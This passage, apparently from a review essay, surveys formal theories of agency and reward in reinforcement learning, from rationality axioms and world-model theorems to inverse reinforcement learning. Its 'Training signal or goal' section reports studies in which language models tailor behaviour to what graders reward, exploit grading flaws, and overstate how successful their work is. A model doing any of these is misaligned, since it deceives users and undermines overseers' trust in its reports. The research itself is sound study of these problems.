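A different approach is to show that any sensible agent must have beliefs, whatever it is made of. Peter Sunehag and Hutter attempted this in *Axioms for Rational Reinforcement Learning* (2011). They consider contracts that pay or cost an amount that depends on the outcome. Roughly, they require a decision maker to accept either each contract or its reverse, to accept combinations of contracts it accepts, and to accept any contract that pays something in every outcome, but never its reverse. It follows that the outcomes can be assigned probabilities such that the decision maker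 accepts contracts with positive expected value and refuses those with negative expected value. If the thermostat were indifferent to a contract that pays 1 if the room is cold and costs 4 if it is warm, its probability for "cold" would have to be 0.8. Sunehag and Hutter extend the argument to sequences of decisions that affect the environment.

This is a real derivation, in the same tradition as von Neumann and Morgenstern's, and it obtains probabilities from requirements that don't mention them. But it assumes the list of outcomes and the value of each payment. It doesn't lead specifically to AIXI, because many sets of probabilities satisfy the axioms, and favouring shorter programs is a further choice. It also doesn't make the beliefs accurate, since a decision maker can be consistent while being certain that a cold room is warm.

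### What competence at many goals requires

An agent needs accurate beliefs to succeed. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) uses this to prove a stronger conclusion, that an agent's policy determines an approximate model of its environment if the agent is good enough at enough goals. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term "world model" covers video generators and learned simulators as well as models that predict the effects of actions. Richens and colleagues use it more narrowly, to mean an estimate P̂ of the probability P that action a in state s leads to state s′.

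Their environment has a finite number of states, all of which the agent can observe and can reach from any other state, and its probabilities don't change over time. The agent has at least two actions, makes no random choices, and receives a goal as well as a history. A simple goal is to bring about one of a set of states or actions now, at the next step or eventually. Compound goals string simple ones together or offer alternatives. A goal's depth n is the length of its longest string. The agent has a failure rate of at most δ if its chance of achieving each goal up to that depth is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The theorem then says that an observer can calculate estimates from the policy such that

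|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

When the thermostat's original room is warm and the heater is off, the room stays warm with probability 3/4. An agent with a failure rate of 10% on goals up to depth 101 would reveal this probability to within 0.065. Making the error ten times smaller would require goals about a hundred times as deep.

The proof works by giving the agent a choice between two goals. Suppose the agent will leave the heater off in a warm room 20 times, reheating the room whenever it cools. It can aim for "the room stays warm at most r times" or "it stays warm more than r times", and its first action shows which goal it has chosen. When r is 14, the second goal is more likely to be met, with a probability of 0.62. When r is 15, the first is more likely, with a probability of 0.59. An optimal agent therefore switches to the first goal at 15, and 15/20 gives 3/4, the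 probability that the room stays warm each time. The observer can work this out from the agent's choices without running the 20 trials, because those choices depend on the probability.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that simpler goals are enough, such as a choice between two streaks. Suppose an agent must bet either that the room will stay warm four times in a row or that it will cool the next time. The chances are 0.32 and 0.25, so an optimal agent bets on staying warm. For five times in a row, the chance of staying warm falls to 0.24, so the agent bets on cooling. Those two choices alone place the probability of staying warm once between 0.724 and 0.755. With such goals, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to (log n)/n, faster than in the original theorem.

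The requirement of several steps matters because, as Richens and colleagues prove, an agent that is optimal only for goals about the very next step need not reveal anything about the size of the probabilities. For example, to keep a warm room warm for one step, it is enough to know that heating is at least as reliable as not heating.

Their experiments suggest that the theorem's conclusion can hold even when its assumptions are not met. They trained agents on random movements through an artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. A simplified version of the method still recovered the probabilities with low average error, and the error fell as the agents became able to handle deeper goals.

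The original theorem also assumes that the agent sees the full state and never acts at random. Cifuentes removes both assumptions, provided that the failure rate is below one half. An agent that tosses a coin between two alternatives is right half the time on average, so nothing can be inferred from its choices. The result for limited observation holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The goals refer to the real states and nothing penalises delay, so an agent can wander at random until it happens to have made the required moves. It only needs to know which alternative is likelier, and it may achieve its goal without being able to tell that it has. Cifuentes notes that if the goals referred to observations instead, an optimal agent wouldn't need to know the underlying world. He also suggests that the result might fail if slow success counted for less.

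### Beliefs that an observer supplies

The world-model theorem doesn't apply to an ordinary thermostat, which has only one goal. But in 1970, Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby claimed that anything that regulates a system well has to be a model of that system, which would include a thermostat. Their theorem doesn't quite prove this. As Richens and colleagues explain, it shows that under strong assumptions a regulator's policy must be deterministic, and a deterministic policy could take the same action in every state.

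Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, repair the claim by changing what it means to have a model. Their agent is a machine with internal states, a rule for choosing an action in each state and a rule for updating the state. An observer picks a "good set" of combined states of agent and environment. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a non-empty set R that the combined system never leaves once inside, so that a system starting in R stays in the good set forever.

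When the agent is in internal state x, the observer interprets it as believing that the environment is in one of the states that R pairs with x. Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs change as a reasonable person's would. After each action and reading, the new belief includes every environment state that is still possible given the old belief. It may also include others, since a person may forget. As long as the system stays in R, the agent "believes" that its goal is satisfied.

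By the theorem's standard, two different interpretations of the same thermostat in the same room can both be correct. Suppose the thermostat's only internal state is its last reading, and the room warms by one degree when the heater is on and cools by one degree when it is off. The sensor reads "cold" at 19 degrees or below and "warm" at 20 or above, and the good temperatures are 18 to 21. If the room starts at 19 with a reading of "cold", it alternates between 19 and 20 forever. If R contains only these two combinations of temperature and reading, the thermostat is certain after a cold reading that the room is at 19. But R can also include 18 with "cold" and 21 with "warm", because the system never leaves this larger set either. With the larger R, the thermostat believes after a cold reading only that the room is at 18 or 19.

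Virgo and colleagues accept that an observer has to choose where the agent's boundary is, what the agent is trying to do and how it is doing it. None of these seems to them to be an inherent property of the system. But they think the choices are constrained, because the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real features of how the system behaves.

Their theorem also covers a doorstop. A doorstop has only one internal state, so its belief never changes, and Virgo and colleagues call this interpretation trivial. A detective who eliminates suspects is at the other extreme. The framework even lets an observer count every combined state as good, which makes anything a good regulator, including the rock. So the theorem doesn't distinguish agents from other things. Whether an interpretation is trivial might distinguish them, but Virgo and colleagues leave a measure of triviality for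 later work.

Their approach grew out of earlier work on interpreting physical systems as Bayesian reasoners. In that work, an interpretation assigns a probability distribution to each internal state, and it is valid if every change of state matches the update that Bayes' rule requires. Biehl and Virgo extended the idea to systems that also act on their beliefs. Reading the counter thermostat's count k as the probability 4ᵏ/(4ᵏ + 1) gives a valid interpretation, and so does reading it as 9ᵏ/(9ᵏ + 1), the formula for a sensor that is right 90% of the time. Virgo and colleagues say that the question of which interpretation is correct makes sense only if it is about something outside the system, such as what its designer intended. The thermostat may have a design sheet that gives the sensor's accuracy, but the gazelle calf has no such sheet.

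### Whether the two results conflict

Richens and colleagues' theorem seems to find a model in the policy, while in Virgo and colleagues' theorem an observer attributes one to the agent. The two results don't contradict each other. Richens and colleagues recover the environment's actual probabilities, and need an agent that succeeds at many goals. In Virgo and colleagues' theorem, the agent needs only one goal, and the observer attributes to it beliefs about the current state of an environment, which doesn't have to be the real one. Virgo and colleagues describe their work as possible groundwork for extracting world models from agents trained on many tasks.

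The two are compatible because extra tasks rule out interpretations. The counter's behavior fits both an 80% and a 90% accurate sensor only because it makes a single kind of decision. Suppose it also had to accept or refuse bets on the room. After one net cold reading, an agent that treats the sensor as 80% accurate would risk up to 4 to win 1 on "cold", and one that treats it as 90% accurate would risk up to 9. Only the second would accept a bet that risks 6 to win 1. A competent general agent makes so many decisions of this kind that few interpretations of the environment's probabilities fit its behavior.

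Even then, some of the observer's choices remain. The world-model theorem takes as given a list of states, a list of actions and a goal that the observer already knows, and the probabilities it recovers are for those states. It therefore gives a determinate answer within a reference frame, but it doesn't determine which frame to use.

The theorem also doesn't show how an agent chooses its actions. A vast table listing the right action for every goal and history would count as competent, and the algorithm would recover the same probabilities from it. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they prove the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it, for example to plan. "Contain" therefore means that the information is present in the policy, whether or not the agent searches forward through a model in the way Butlin describes.

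Researchers can also look for evidence inside the agent, often by training a "probe" to read features of the world from a network's internal activity. Richens and colleagues point out that this can leave it unclear whether the model of the world is in the network, in the probe or in both. Their own method can instead miss what an agent knows, because an agent that knows a lot may still plan badly and make poor choices.

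They also describe a variant that recovers the agent's own view of the world, right or wrong. Instead of assuming that the agent usually succeeds, it assumes that the agent acts nearly optimally by its own model. This requires much less than the axioms of rational choice, but the observer must assume from the start that the agent has a model.

### Whether an agent is still learning

The bare definition also doesn't distinguish agents that learn from agents that don't, even though learning seems to be something an observer could discover inside an agent. A thermostat that learns is one fixed function of its history, just like one that doesn't. Abel and colleagues recover the distinction in their definition of continual reinforcement learning by choosing a set of simpler agent functions, which they call a basis. An agent learns, relative to that basis, by switching between its members as it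 gains experience. It has stopped learning if, after some possible history, it will behave like one member of the basis from then on, whatever happens. If there is no such history, it is a continual learner.

For any agent and environment, there are provably infinitely many bases that don't contain the agent itself but describe it as switching among their members. Whether the agent ever stops switching can depend on which basis one picks.

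Whether the counter thermostat is a continual learner depends on the choice of basis. If the basis has two members, "always heat" and "always off", the thermostat switches between them as the count crosses two. However long it has been running, an unlucky run of readings could make it switch again, so it is a continual learner. A second basis replaces "always heat" with a thermostat that is identical to the counter except that it heats at the first step, before any reading has arrived. The counter behaves like "always off" at the first step and exactly like the new member from then on. Relative to this basis, the same thermostat in the same room finished learning after one step.

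Abel and colleagues argue that this doesn't make their definition empty. They conjecture that any definition of learning will depend on an arbitrary choice of reference object. In practice, they say, the choice follows from how the agent is built. If an agent is a neural network, the natural basis is the set of behaviours the network could have with different weights, and learning is the process that changes the weights.

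That is a good answer for a designer, who chose the network. It's weaker for someone observing an animal, who wants to find out, among other things, where the line falls between learning something new and applying what the animal already knows. Some bases are also less sensible than others. The second basis above includes a near copy of the agent it is supposed to explain. It would be reasonable to exclude such cases, but that would require a rule for what counts as a near copy, which the definition doesn't provide.

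In their work on bounded agents, Abel and colleagues give a criterion that doesn't need a basis. An agent's behaviour has converged once the smallest number of states needed to produce its future behaviour in that environment can no longer fall. This number never rises, because a machine that can produce everything the agent might do from today can also produce everything it might do from tomorrow. A whole number can fall only finitely many times, so every bounded agent eventually converges. The chip with 21 counts has converged from the start, because it might still need any of its counts, even though it has not yet formed an estimate of the room. The criterion is less arbitrary than a choice of basis, but it measures how much memory the agent may still use and doesn't identify learning in the ordinary sense.

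### Whether reward is enough to build a state

In the textbook MDP the state is given, and in the thermostat example the designer chose a state update that keeps a count. An agent that has to build its own state needs some basis for deciding what to keep. The obvious answer is to keep whatever leads to more reward.

In *Cohering Reinforcement Learning*, Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup (2026) argue that this is not enough. They begin with the Markov assumption, which holds that the present state contains everything relevant. If that is true, an agent only has to choose where to go next. If it isn't, some actions serve to produce a better state. For example, people tidy a workspace before starting work, and expert Tetris players rotate pieces on the screen when they could do it in their heads. In a well-known philosophical example, a man with Alzheimer's disease writes an address in a notebook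 that he always carries and uses as other people use memory.

Such actions bring no immediate reward and help only later, by improving the agent's decisions. Standard methods have trouble linking the later reward to the earlier action. The Bellman equation treats the effects of a missing piece of state as noise, so an agent may discover the value of taking notes only by luck and by averaging over a lot of experience. Harutyunyan and colleagues add that builders of deep learning systems routinely include extra training objectives to shape the agent's internal representation, which suggests that reward alone isn't enough in practice.

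They propose a second principle, "coherence", meaning a good fit between the agent and its environment. To express it they replace real numbers with complex ones. Many learning systems estimate the value of an action by multiplying features, which describe how the environment appears, by weights, which describe what the agent values. A complex number has a size and an angle. If a feature φ and a weight w differ in angle by d, their product is

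w\*φ = |w||φ| (cos d + i sin d),

where w\* is w with its angle reversed. When the angles match, d is 0 and the product is an ordinary real number. Otherwise part of it is imaginary, and Harutyunyan and colleagues interpret that part as unresolved confusion. An agent could then increase an action's real value by bringing the angles into line, without any additional reward.

The paper is a conceptual sketch with no algorithm or experiment, and it leaves the technical development for later. One obstacle is that complex numbers have no natural order, so "choose the action with the highest value" needs a new meaning. Harutyunyan and colleagues acknowledge this and see it as an opportunity, because taking a maximum is a major source of instability in existing methods.

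Whether the argument succeeds depends on what reward is supposed to do. Reward can already serve as a standard for comparing state updates. Among all thermostats with at most 21 states, those that earn the most reward have the best states for the purpose. Harutyunyan and colleagues don't deny this. They say that organising a workspace may and should lead to more reward, but that the wish for reward isn't what drives it. Their claim is therefore about what a learner needs to find a good state. The difficulty of assigning credit gives this claim some support, but it doesn't show that the learner needs a separate principle, because a better way of tracing delayed reward back to note-taking might also work.

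Experiments by Martin and colleagues suggest that ordinary reward can at least teach an agent to use information stored outside it, in this case a fading trail. But the trail appeared automatically wherever a program went, so the programs didn't have to learn to leave one. Harutyunyan and colleagues say reward explains that kind of learning badly.

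## What the reward function adds, and where it belongs

The parts of the definition covered so far describe a system that takes in signals, keeps a state and sends signals out, but they don't give it a goal. Reward is meant to do that. For example, a thermostat that leaves a cold room cold behaves differently from an ordinary one, but we can say it behaves worse only if the definition includes a reward.

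Adding a reward function doesn't exclude the rock, though. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks* (2024) gives a short proof that any rule that picks one action in each state is optimal for some reward function. The proof uses a reward of 0 for the action the rule picks and −1 for every other. For the rock on the hillside, "stay" earns 0 and "roll" earns −1, so the rock gets the highest possible total. If any reward function is allowed, having one doesn't distinguish agents from other things. Reward could still belong in the definition if it followed from weaker assumptions, as utility follows from von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.

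### The reward hypothesis and its five axioms

In 2004 Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that all goals and purposes can be well thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number the agent receives. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, described intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) point out in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that if both are right, solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build artificial intelligence.

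"Settling the Reward Hypothesis" turns the hypothesis into a statement that one can prove. It defines a goal as a set of preferences between histories, and between gambles whose outcomes are histories. One policy is better than another if, from some point on, it always leads to a preferred gamble. A reward r and a discount γ that depend only on the latest observation and action (that is, are Markov) can rank all policies in the same order exactly when the preferences satisfy five axioms. The first four are von Neumann and Morgenstern's.

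Completeness requires that, of any two gambles, one is at least as good as the other. Someone torn between staying with his family and leaving to become a painter may have no such ranking. He isn't indifferent either, because a small bonus on one side would then settle the matter, and it doesn't. Bernard Williams based this example on the life of Gauguin, and it came up when Abel presented *Three Dogmas* in March 2026. Hadi reports in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning (David Abel)* that the neuroscientist Michael DeWeese replied that brains have a common currency, roughly dopamine, for things as different as a walk on the beach and an apple. That may explain how a brain reaches a decision, but the painter has to do something whether or not he has ranked his options, so his decision doesn't show that he had a ranking.

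Transitivity requires that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Bowling and colleagues say no coherent goal violates it. But a robot cook's goal could be to make whatever most of its three owners prefer, and majorities can favour pasta over rice, rice over soup and soup over pasta.

Independence requires that a preference between A and B survives when each is mixed with the same chance of a third outcome C. Limits on averages break it. Suppose a thermostat should provide as much comfort as possible while using at most 5 units of energy on average (the numbers are only illustrative):

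| Option | Comfort | Energy | Within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 5 | yes |
| B | 6 | 7 | no |
| C | 0 | 1 | yes |
| A or C, by coin toss | 1.5 | 3 | yes |
| B or C, by coin toss | 3 | 4 | yes |

A is better than B because B exceeds the energy limit. If each is mixed with C, both of the resulting gambles are within the limit, and the one containing B is better. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example, and engineers often set goals of this form.

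Continuity requires that if A is better than B, and B better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. A designer who gives fire safety absolute priority over comfort rejects this. If A is a warm room, B a cold room and C a fire, any chance of fire makes the gamble worse than the cold room. With no chance of fire, the gamble is just the warm room, which is better than the cold one, so no gamble is exactly as good as the cold room. In practice, a very large penalty for fire would lead to nearly the same decisions, so this exception matters less than the one about averages.

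The fifth axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference, is about timing. Write t·A for a future that begins with the step t and continues with A, and u for utility. Given the other four axioms, the fifth amounts to

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)].

Since γ(t) lies between 0 and 1, putting the same step before two futures can shrink the difference in their value but can't reverse which one is preferred. Someone who likes variety breaks this axiom, because she prefers pasta tomorrow if she eats fish today, and fish tomorrow if she eats pasta today.

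Risk aversion can also break it. Suppose an agent first receives 0 or 1 at random and may then choose to receive 0 or 1. Always choosing 1 gives an average total of 1.5 with a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first amount always gives a total of exactly 1. If the goal is to maximize the average total minus a multiple of the variance, and that multiple is greater than two, the second policy is better, but it requires remembering the first amount. In *Three Dogmas*, Abel and colleagues instead attribute conflicts between risk and reward to the independence axiom, but a penalty on variance can break both axioms.

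### How much the axioms derive

When the axioms hold, utility takes the familiar form

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h),

and the reward r is unique except for its scale. This is a real derivation. The axioms mention preferences and probabilities, and a sum of discounted rewards comes out. Even the discount comes from the preferences, whereas a designer would ordinarily choose it.

The first four axioms are enough for a reward that depends on the whole history. We can define each step's reward as the change that step makes to the utility of the history so far, but an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute it. The person who likes variety has this kind of reward, because the value of tonight's pasta depends on last night's dinner. She also has a Markov reward if each observation includes last night's dinner. So whether a goal has a Markov reward depends partly on what we count as an observation.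 Designers can choose this, but observers often can't determine it.

The derivation also starts from an interface and a full set of preferences over gambles, including gambles the system will never face. A designer can form such preferences by thinking about the gambles, but it is unclear whether a gazelle calf has them, and a rock has none. Hadi reports Abel's own view that the formal result shifts the question to preferences without explaining where they come from, and that there is no consensus on treating goals as preferences. A system that has preferences between possible futures is already goal-directed in an important sense, so the theorem shows how to write an existing goal as a reward but doesn't explain what gives a system that goal.

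The theorem's uniqueness result is also of limited help to an observer, because it requires all the preferences and behaviour reveals only some of them. This is why the thermostat's policy didn't reveal its heating cost.

### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

A designer may also start from the desired behaviour. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) imagine that Alice must convey a task to a learner, Bob, by choosing a reward. In the simplest version, the task is a list of acceptable policies. A reward expresses the task if all acceptable policies earn the same expected return from the starting state and every other policy earns less.

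One of their counterexamples has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are the two that take different actions in the two states. The difficulty is easy to see with a light that alternates between red and green, starting with red, and an agent that can press a left or a right button. (The light is an illustration.) Over one cycle, the acceptable policies earn

r(red, left) + γ r(green, right) and

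r(red, right) + γ r(green, left).

The unacceptable policies, which always press the same button, earn

r(red, left) + γ r(green, left) and

r(red, right) + γ r(green, right).

The same four terms appear in both pairs, so their totals are equal. If both acceptable policies earn M, the other two earn M on average, so at least one of them earns at least M. Swapping the pairs shows that no Markov reward can single out "always press the same button" either. The general reason is that an optimal policy may pick any of the best actions in each state, so a mixture of two optimal policies is optimal too, as *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* also proves. For the same reason, no Markov reward makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy.

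In Bowling and colleagues' terms, the task with the light breaks the fifth axiom, as the wish for variety did. One fix is for the state to record which button the agent pressed last. Later work by Abel's group resolved their counterexample by constructing a new state.

Their other counterexample is less troubling. A thermostat that starts in a warm room and heats whenever the room is warm is never in a cold room. What it would do in the cold doesn't affect its history, so no reward can favour one behaviour in the cold over another. Bowling and colleagues don't count this as a failure, because for them goals concern outcomes and the outcomes are identical. A designer might still care what the thermostat would do in the cold, but probably because the room might get cold. If there is any chance of that, different behaviours in the cold can produce different histories, and a reward can favour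 one over another.

Such tasks also arise outside contrived examples. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random lists of acceptable policies at each of many settings, mostly in worlds with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some lists had no Markov reward, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random lists may be less orderly than the tasks people actually want done, so these shares don't measure how often a real designer would run into the problem. Allowing the acceptable policies to differ in value also helps. A higher reward for "left" than for "right" is then enough to rule out only the policy that always presses "right".

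They also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both. Alice therefore has to know which environment Bob will be in before she can choose a reward. This fits their suggestion that reward is a language for conveying a task to a learner, and may be distinct from the task itself.

### Inside the body but outside the learner

Sutton and Barto put the calculation of reward outside the agent because reward defines the task. If an agent could set its own reward at will, it could choose the maximum and ignore everything else.

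One could object that this mistakes a convenience of the formalism for a fact about agents. A wolf and a sheep in the same meadow want different things, and the natural explanation is that the animals differ. If reward belongs to the environment, we have to say instead that their environments differ. We can't settle the question mathematically, because a function from histories to numbers gives the same numbers whether we place it in the agent or in the environment. Beechey and colleagues explicitly leave open whether their agent's reward comes from outside or inside the agent.

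Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, remove part of the conflict by drawing two boundaries, an outer one around the organism and an inner one around the part that learns and decides. The internal environment between them includes a "critic" that produces reward, such as an animal's dopamine system. Reward is then inside the wolf but outside its learning system. They call the usual picture, in which reward arrives from the external world, seriously misleading about animals.

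This agrees with Sutton and Barto's rule and also explains why the wolf and the sheep differ. But it depends on finding an inner boundary, which is easier in a program than in a brain. That boundary also matters to designers. Beechey and colleagues want to move the checking of results, which produces the reward, from the environment into the agent by gradually replacing outside judges with learned ones. If the part that chooses actions could also rewrite the judge, it could give itself the maximum reward, so the program would still need a boundary between the two.

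People who train a system to serve their own goals have a good reason to keep reward outside the agent. Bowling and colleagues cover this case by including a designer who may observe more than the agent does. A chemist might measure the purity of a bioreactor's product in a laboratory, while the controller has only a thermometer. The controller can't compute the reward from its own readings, so somebody has to send it. To the controller, the reward is one more incoming number. It counts as a reward because the controller learns to get more of it, which is a fact about the controller. Hadi reports that Abel makes a similar point, that reward takes on meaning only once it enters an optimisation process.

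### Fitness outside, reward inside

Nobody designed the wolf's critic, so what it rewards needs another explanation. Singh and colleagues suggest evolution, and they distinguish reward from fitness. Fitness is an external measure of an agent's whole history, and the learner never sees it. For a given learner and range of environments, the best reward function is the one that leads to the highest expected fitness.

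They tested the idea in a grid of 36 squares, with barriers dividing it into four rooms. Food was always available in one corner and water in another, and the corners changed from one simulated lifetime to the next. Eating stopped the agent's hunger for a single step, and each step without hunger added 1 to its fitness. Water added nothing. But a thirsty agent couldn't eat, and after a drink thirst returned with a probability of 0.1 at each step. The agents learned by Q-learning over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each assigning a value between −1 and 1 to the four combinations of hunger and thirst. The best was:

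| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

An agent is hungry nearly all the time, so the top row matters most, and in that row thirst lowers the reward by 0.04. Every reward function that beat the best one based on fitness alone included a penalty for thirst. The penalty had to be about the right size, because agents that were rewarded too much for avoiding thirst drank plenty and ate too little.

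In a second experiment, food was in two boxes, and the agent had to open a box and eat on the next step, before the food escaped. In one version, there was no food for the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps. The best reward function penalized hunger slightly less when the agent had opened a box. Agents with this reward opened boxes long before doing so was useful, and could feed efficiently as soon as food appeared. Agents with the best fitness-based reward still had to learn to open boxes at that point. Singh and colleagues compare the early box-opening to play and curiosity.

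The extra rewards help because the learner is limited. An agent that could work out the best policy at once would drink even without a penalty for thirst, since it must drink in order to eat. So the best reward depends on the learner as well as on the environment and the measure of fitness. This makes it hard to treat reward as simply a statement of the agent's purpose.

The researchers chose the fitness measure themselves and searched the reward functions exhaustively, so the experiments don't show that evolution would find the same ones. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death* (2024) comes closer. Each agent inherits a parent's reward function, with mutations, and learns from it during its life. Agents that keep up their energy live longer and have more children. Starting from random reward functions, the population evolved positive rewards for food.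 Rewards for movement split into two groups, one slightly negative and the other strongly positive, although a strong reward for moving can make an agent wastefully active. Selection for survival didn't lead to a single reward function, so an observer who knew exactly what evolution had favoured would still have to examine the animal to find its reward.

### Training signal or goal

A trained system may pursue something that is neither the outer measure nor the reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of a program rewarded for collecting a coin. Because the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, the program learned to run right instead of looking for the coin.

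At least three policies would have earned full reward in that game. One heads for the coin, one runs right, and one does whatever raises the score. Training doesn't distinguish between them, because in many methods the training program uses reward to decide how much to strengthen whatever produced the recent actions, and the policy neither pursues the reward nor receives it. If running right produced those actions, the tendency to run right gets stronger. To find out whether a system pursues reward as such, one would have to separate reward from the coin, for example with a button that raises the score without the coin. A system trained on coins has no particular reason to press it. Similarly, evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but most people want many other things more.

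The proofs that learners such as Q-learning eventually find an optimal policy for their reward assume that the learner keeps trying every action in every state. A real system doesn't do this, so it may never discover the button.

One reply is that some algorithms, such as R-Max and AIXI, are built to pursue reward. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer Gwern has argued that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms, and it asks for proofs or experiments that would show how broad. But even R-Max pursues the reward in its learned table, so if the real reward changes after R-Max has stopped learning, it will keep following the table.

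A better reply for language models accepts that training strengthens whatever leads to reward. Before reinforcement learning begins, a language model has already learned about graders and rewards from text. It then trains on mathematics, programming and many other tasks, all of which are graded. Working out what the grader rewards and doing it earns reward on all of them, so training could easily strengthen that habit.

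Højmark and colleagues tested whether it does, using versions of OpenAI's model o3 saved during training aimed at capabilities, before any safety training. They wrote synthetic documents, such as news articles and academic papers, and trained two copies of each version on them. One copy's documents implied that graders reward a certain feature of computer code and that another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, wants the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed the two. If f is the feature, the "grader gap" is

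rate of f when the grader favours f − rate of f when the grader opposes it.

The gap would be negative for a model that always served the other authority and zero for one that ignored both. It tended to grow during training. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, with no grader involved, the average gap stayed small. Apollo Research, which did the work with OpenAI, puts the sensitivity at 40% for a late version and 24% for an earlier one. In two tests of honesty, one of which required breaking a promise to finish a task, the late version's behaviour also depended much more on which answer it believed the grader rewarded.

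The measure gave sensible results where the researchers knew what to expect. On one coding feature, the average gap for another model, gpt-oss-120b, rose from 33 to 86 percentage points after training that taught the model to exploit flaws in its grading.

These results count against the prediction that trained systems will take little interest in reward, but they don't show that o3 wants reward for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking even if it satisfies the grader only as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. They also tested unfinished versions of a model from 2025. In *a toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, the released o3 scored lower than two of these versions, and the safety training in between is a likely reason. But reasoning about reward increased when developers gave more capabilities training to models that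 had already had safety training.

Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's reports on two newer models, both released in 2026. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the network's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. Fable 5 increasingly kept track of whether it could exploit its environment for reward, and this sometimes affected what it did. These findings are weaker evidence than the o3 experiment because a model can be aware of a grader without trying to satisfy it.

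People disagree about how to interpret this kind of behaviour. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* distinguishes reflexes that reward has instilled from flexible pursuit of reward. It finds that Opus keeps making its work look more successful than it is, even after a user has clearly objected and the model has acknowledged the objection. A system trying to please whoever judges it would stop, so this looks more like a reflex. Critics reply that models do adapt to what they believe a grader wants, and the author accepts this. One system could easily have both, with fixed habits in ordinary use and flexible pursuit of reward when it believes it is being graded.

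The o3 experiment makes it harder to say where such a system's reward belongs. The researchers changed what the copies believed about graders, and the copies behaved differently in tests where no reward was updating them. The environment's reward function can't explain the difference. An explanation has to include the model's beliefs about what earns reward, which are part of the agent.

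## Recovering reward from behaviour when the planner is known

Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's reward function from its behaviour. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces the problem to 1964, when Rudolf Kalman asked whether one could observe a controller's optimal policy and recover the costs that the controller minimises. Stuart Russell raised the problem for machine learning in 1998 and formalised it with Andrew Ng in 2000.

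How accurate the recovered reward must be depends on its purpose. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that someone who only wants to imitate an expert can use any reward that helps to reproduce the expert's behaviour. But someone who wants to know what the expert is trying to achieve, or to predict what the expert will do when the environment changes, needs the expert's own reward. Recognising an agent's parts also requires the agent's own reward.

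Suppose the observer knows everything except the reward function: the boundary, the states and actions, the transition probabilities, the discount rate and the planner, which turns a reward function into a policy. Earlier sections gave reasons to doubt that an observer could find all of this, but assuming it lets us ask whether behaviour would then determine the reward.

Most work assumes one of three planners. An optimal planner always picks an action with the highest value. A Boltzmann-rational planner picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(βQ\*(s, a)), so it makes mistakes that lose little value more often than mistakes that lose a lot. A higher β means fewer mistakes overall. An entropy-regularised planner maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices random.

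### Many rewards for one optimal policy

If the reward is zero everywhere, every policy earns the same total, so every policy is optimal. A reward of zero therefore fits the behaviour of a thermostat, a rock or anything else whose outputs we can call decisions. This result goes back to Russell (1998) and Ng and Russell (2000). Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) use it in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* to argue that an observer needs a further principle, such as Occam's razor, to decide whether a system is pursuing a goal in any meaningful sense.

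Banning constant rewards doesn't solve the problem. In 1999 Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell described potential shaping, which assigns an arbitrary number Φ, the potential, to each state and changes the reward to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Take the thermostat's room with a discount rate of 0.9, and let Φ be 0 for cold and 10 for warm. (The thermostat calculations in this section are illustrations and come from no source.)

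| Room now | Action | Room next | Original reward | Shaping adds | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cold | heat | warm | 0.3 | 9 | 9.3 |
| cold | off | cold | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| warm | heat | warm | 0.3 | −1 | −0.7 |
| warm | off | warm | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| warm | off | cold | 0 | −10 | −10 |

The new reward looks like a different goal because it gives a lot for warming a cold room and nothing for a warm room with the heater off. But a thermostat with this reward gains nothing by letting the room cool so that it can warm it again. Cooling and rewarming adds −10 + 0.9 × 9 = −1.9, the same as keeping the room warm for those two steps, which adds −1 − 0.9 × 1 = −1.9.

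The same cancellation happens on every path. Shaping adds an amount when the agent enters a state and subtracts the same amount, after discounting, when the agent leaves it, so only −Φ for the starting state remains. Every policy therefore loses 10 if the room starts warm and nothing if it starts cold, so the policies keep their order and the ordinary thermostat's policy remains optimal.

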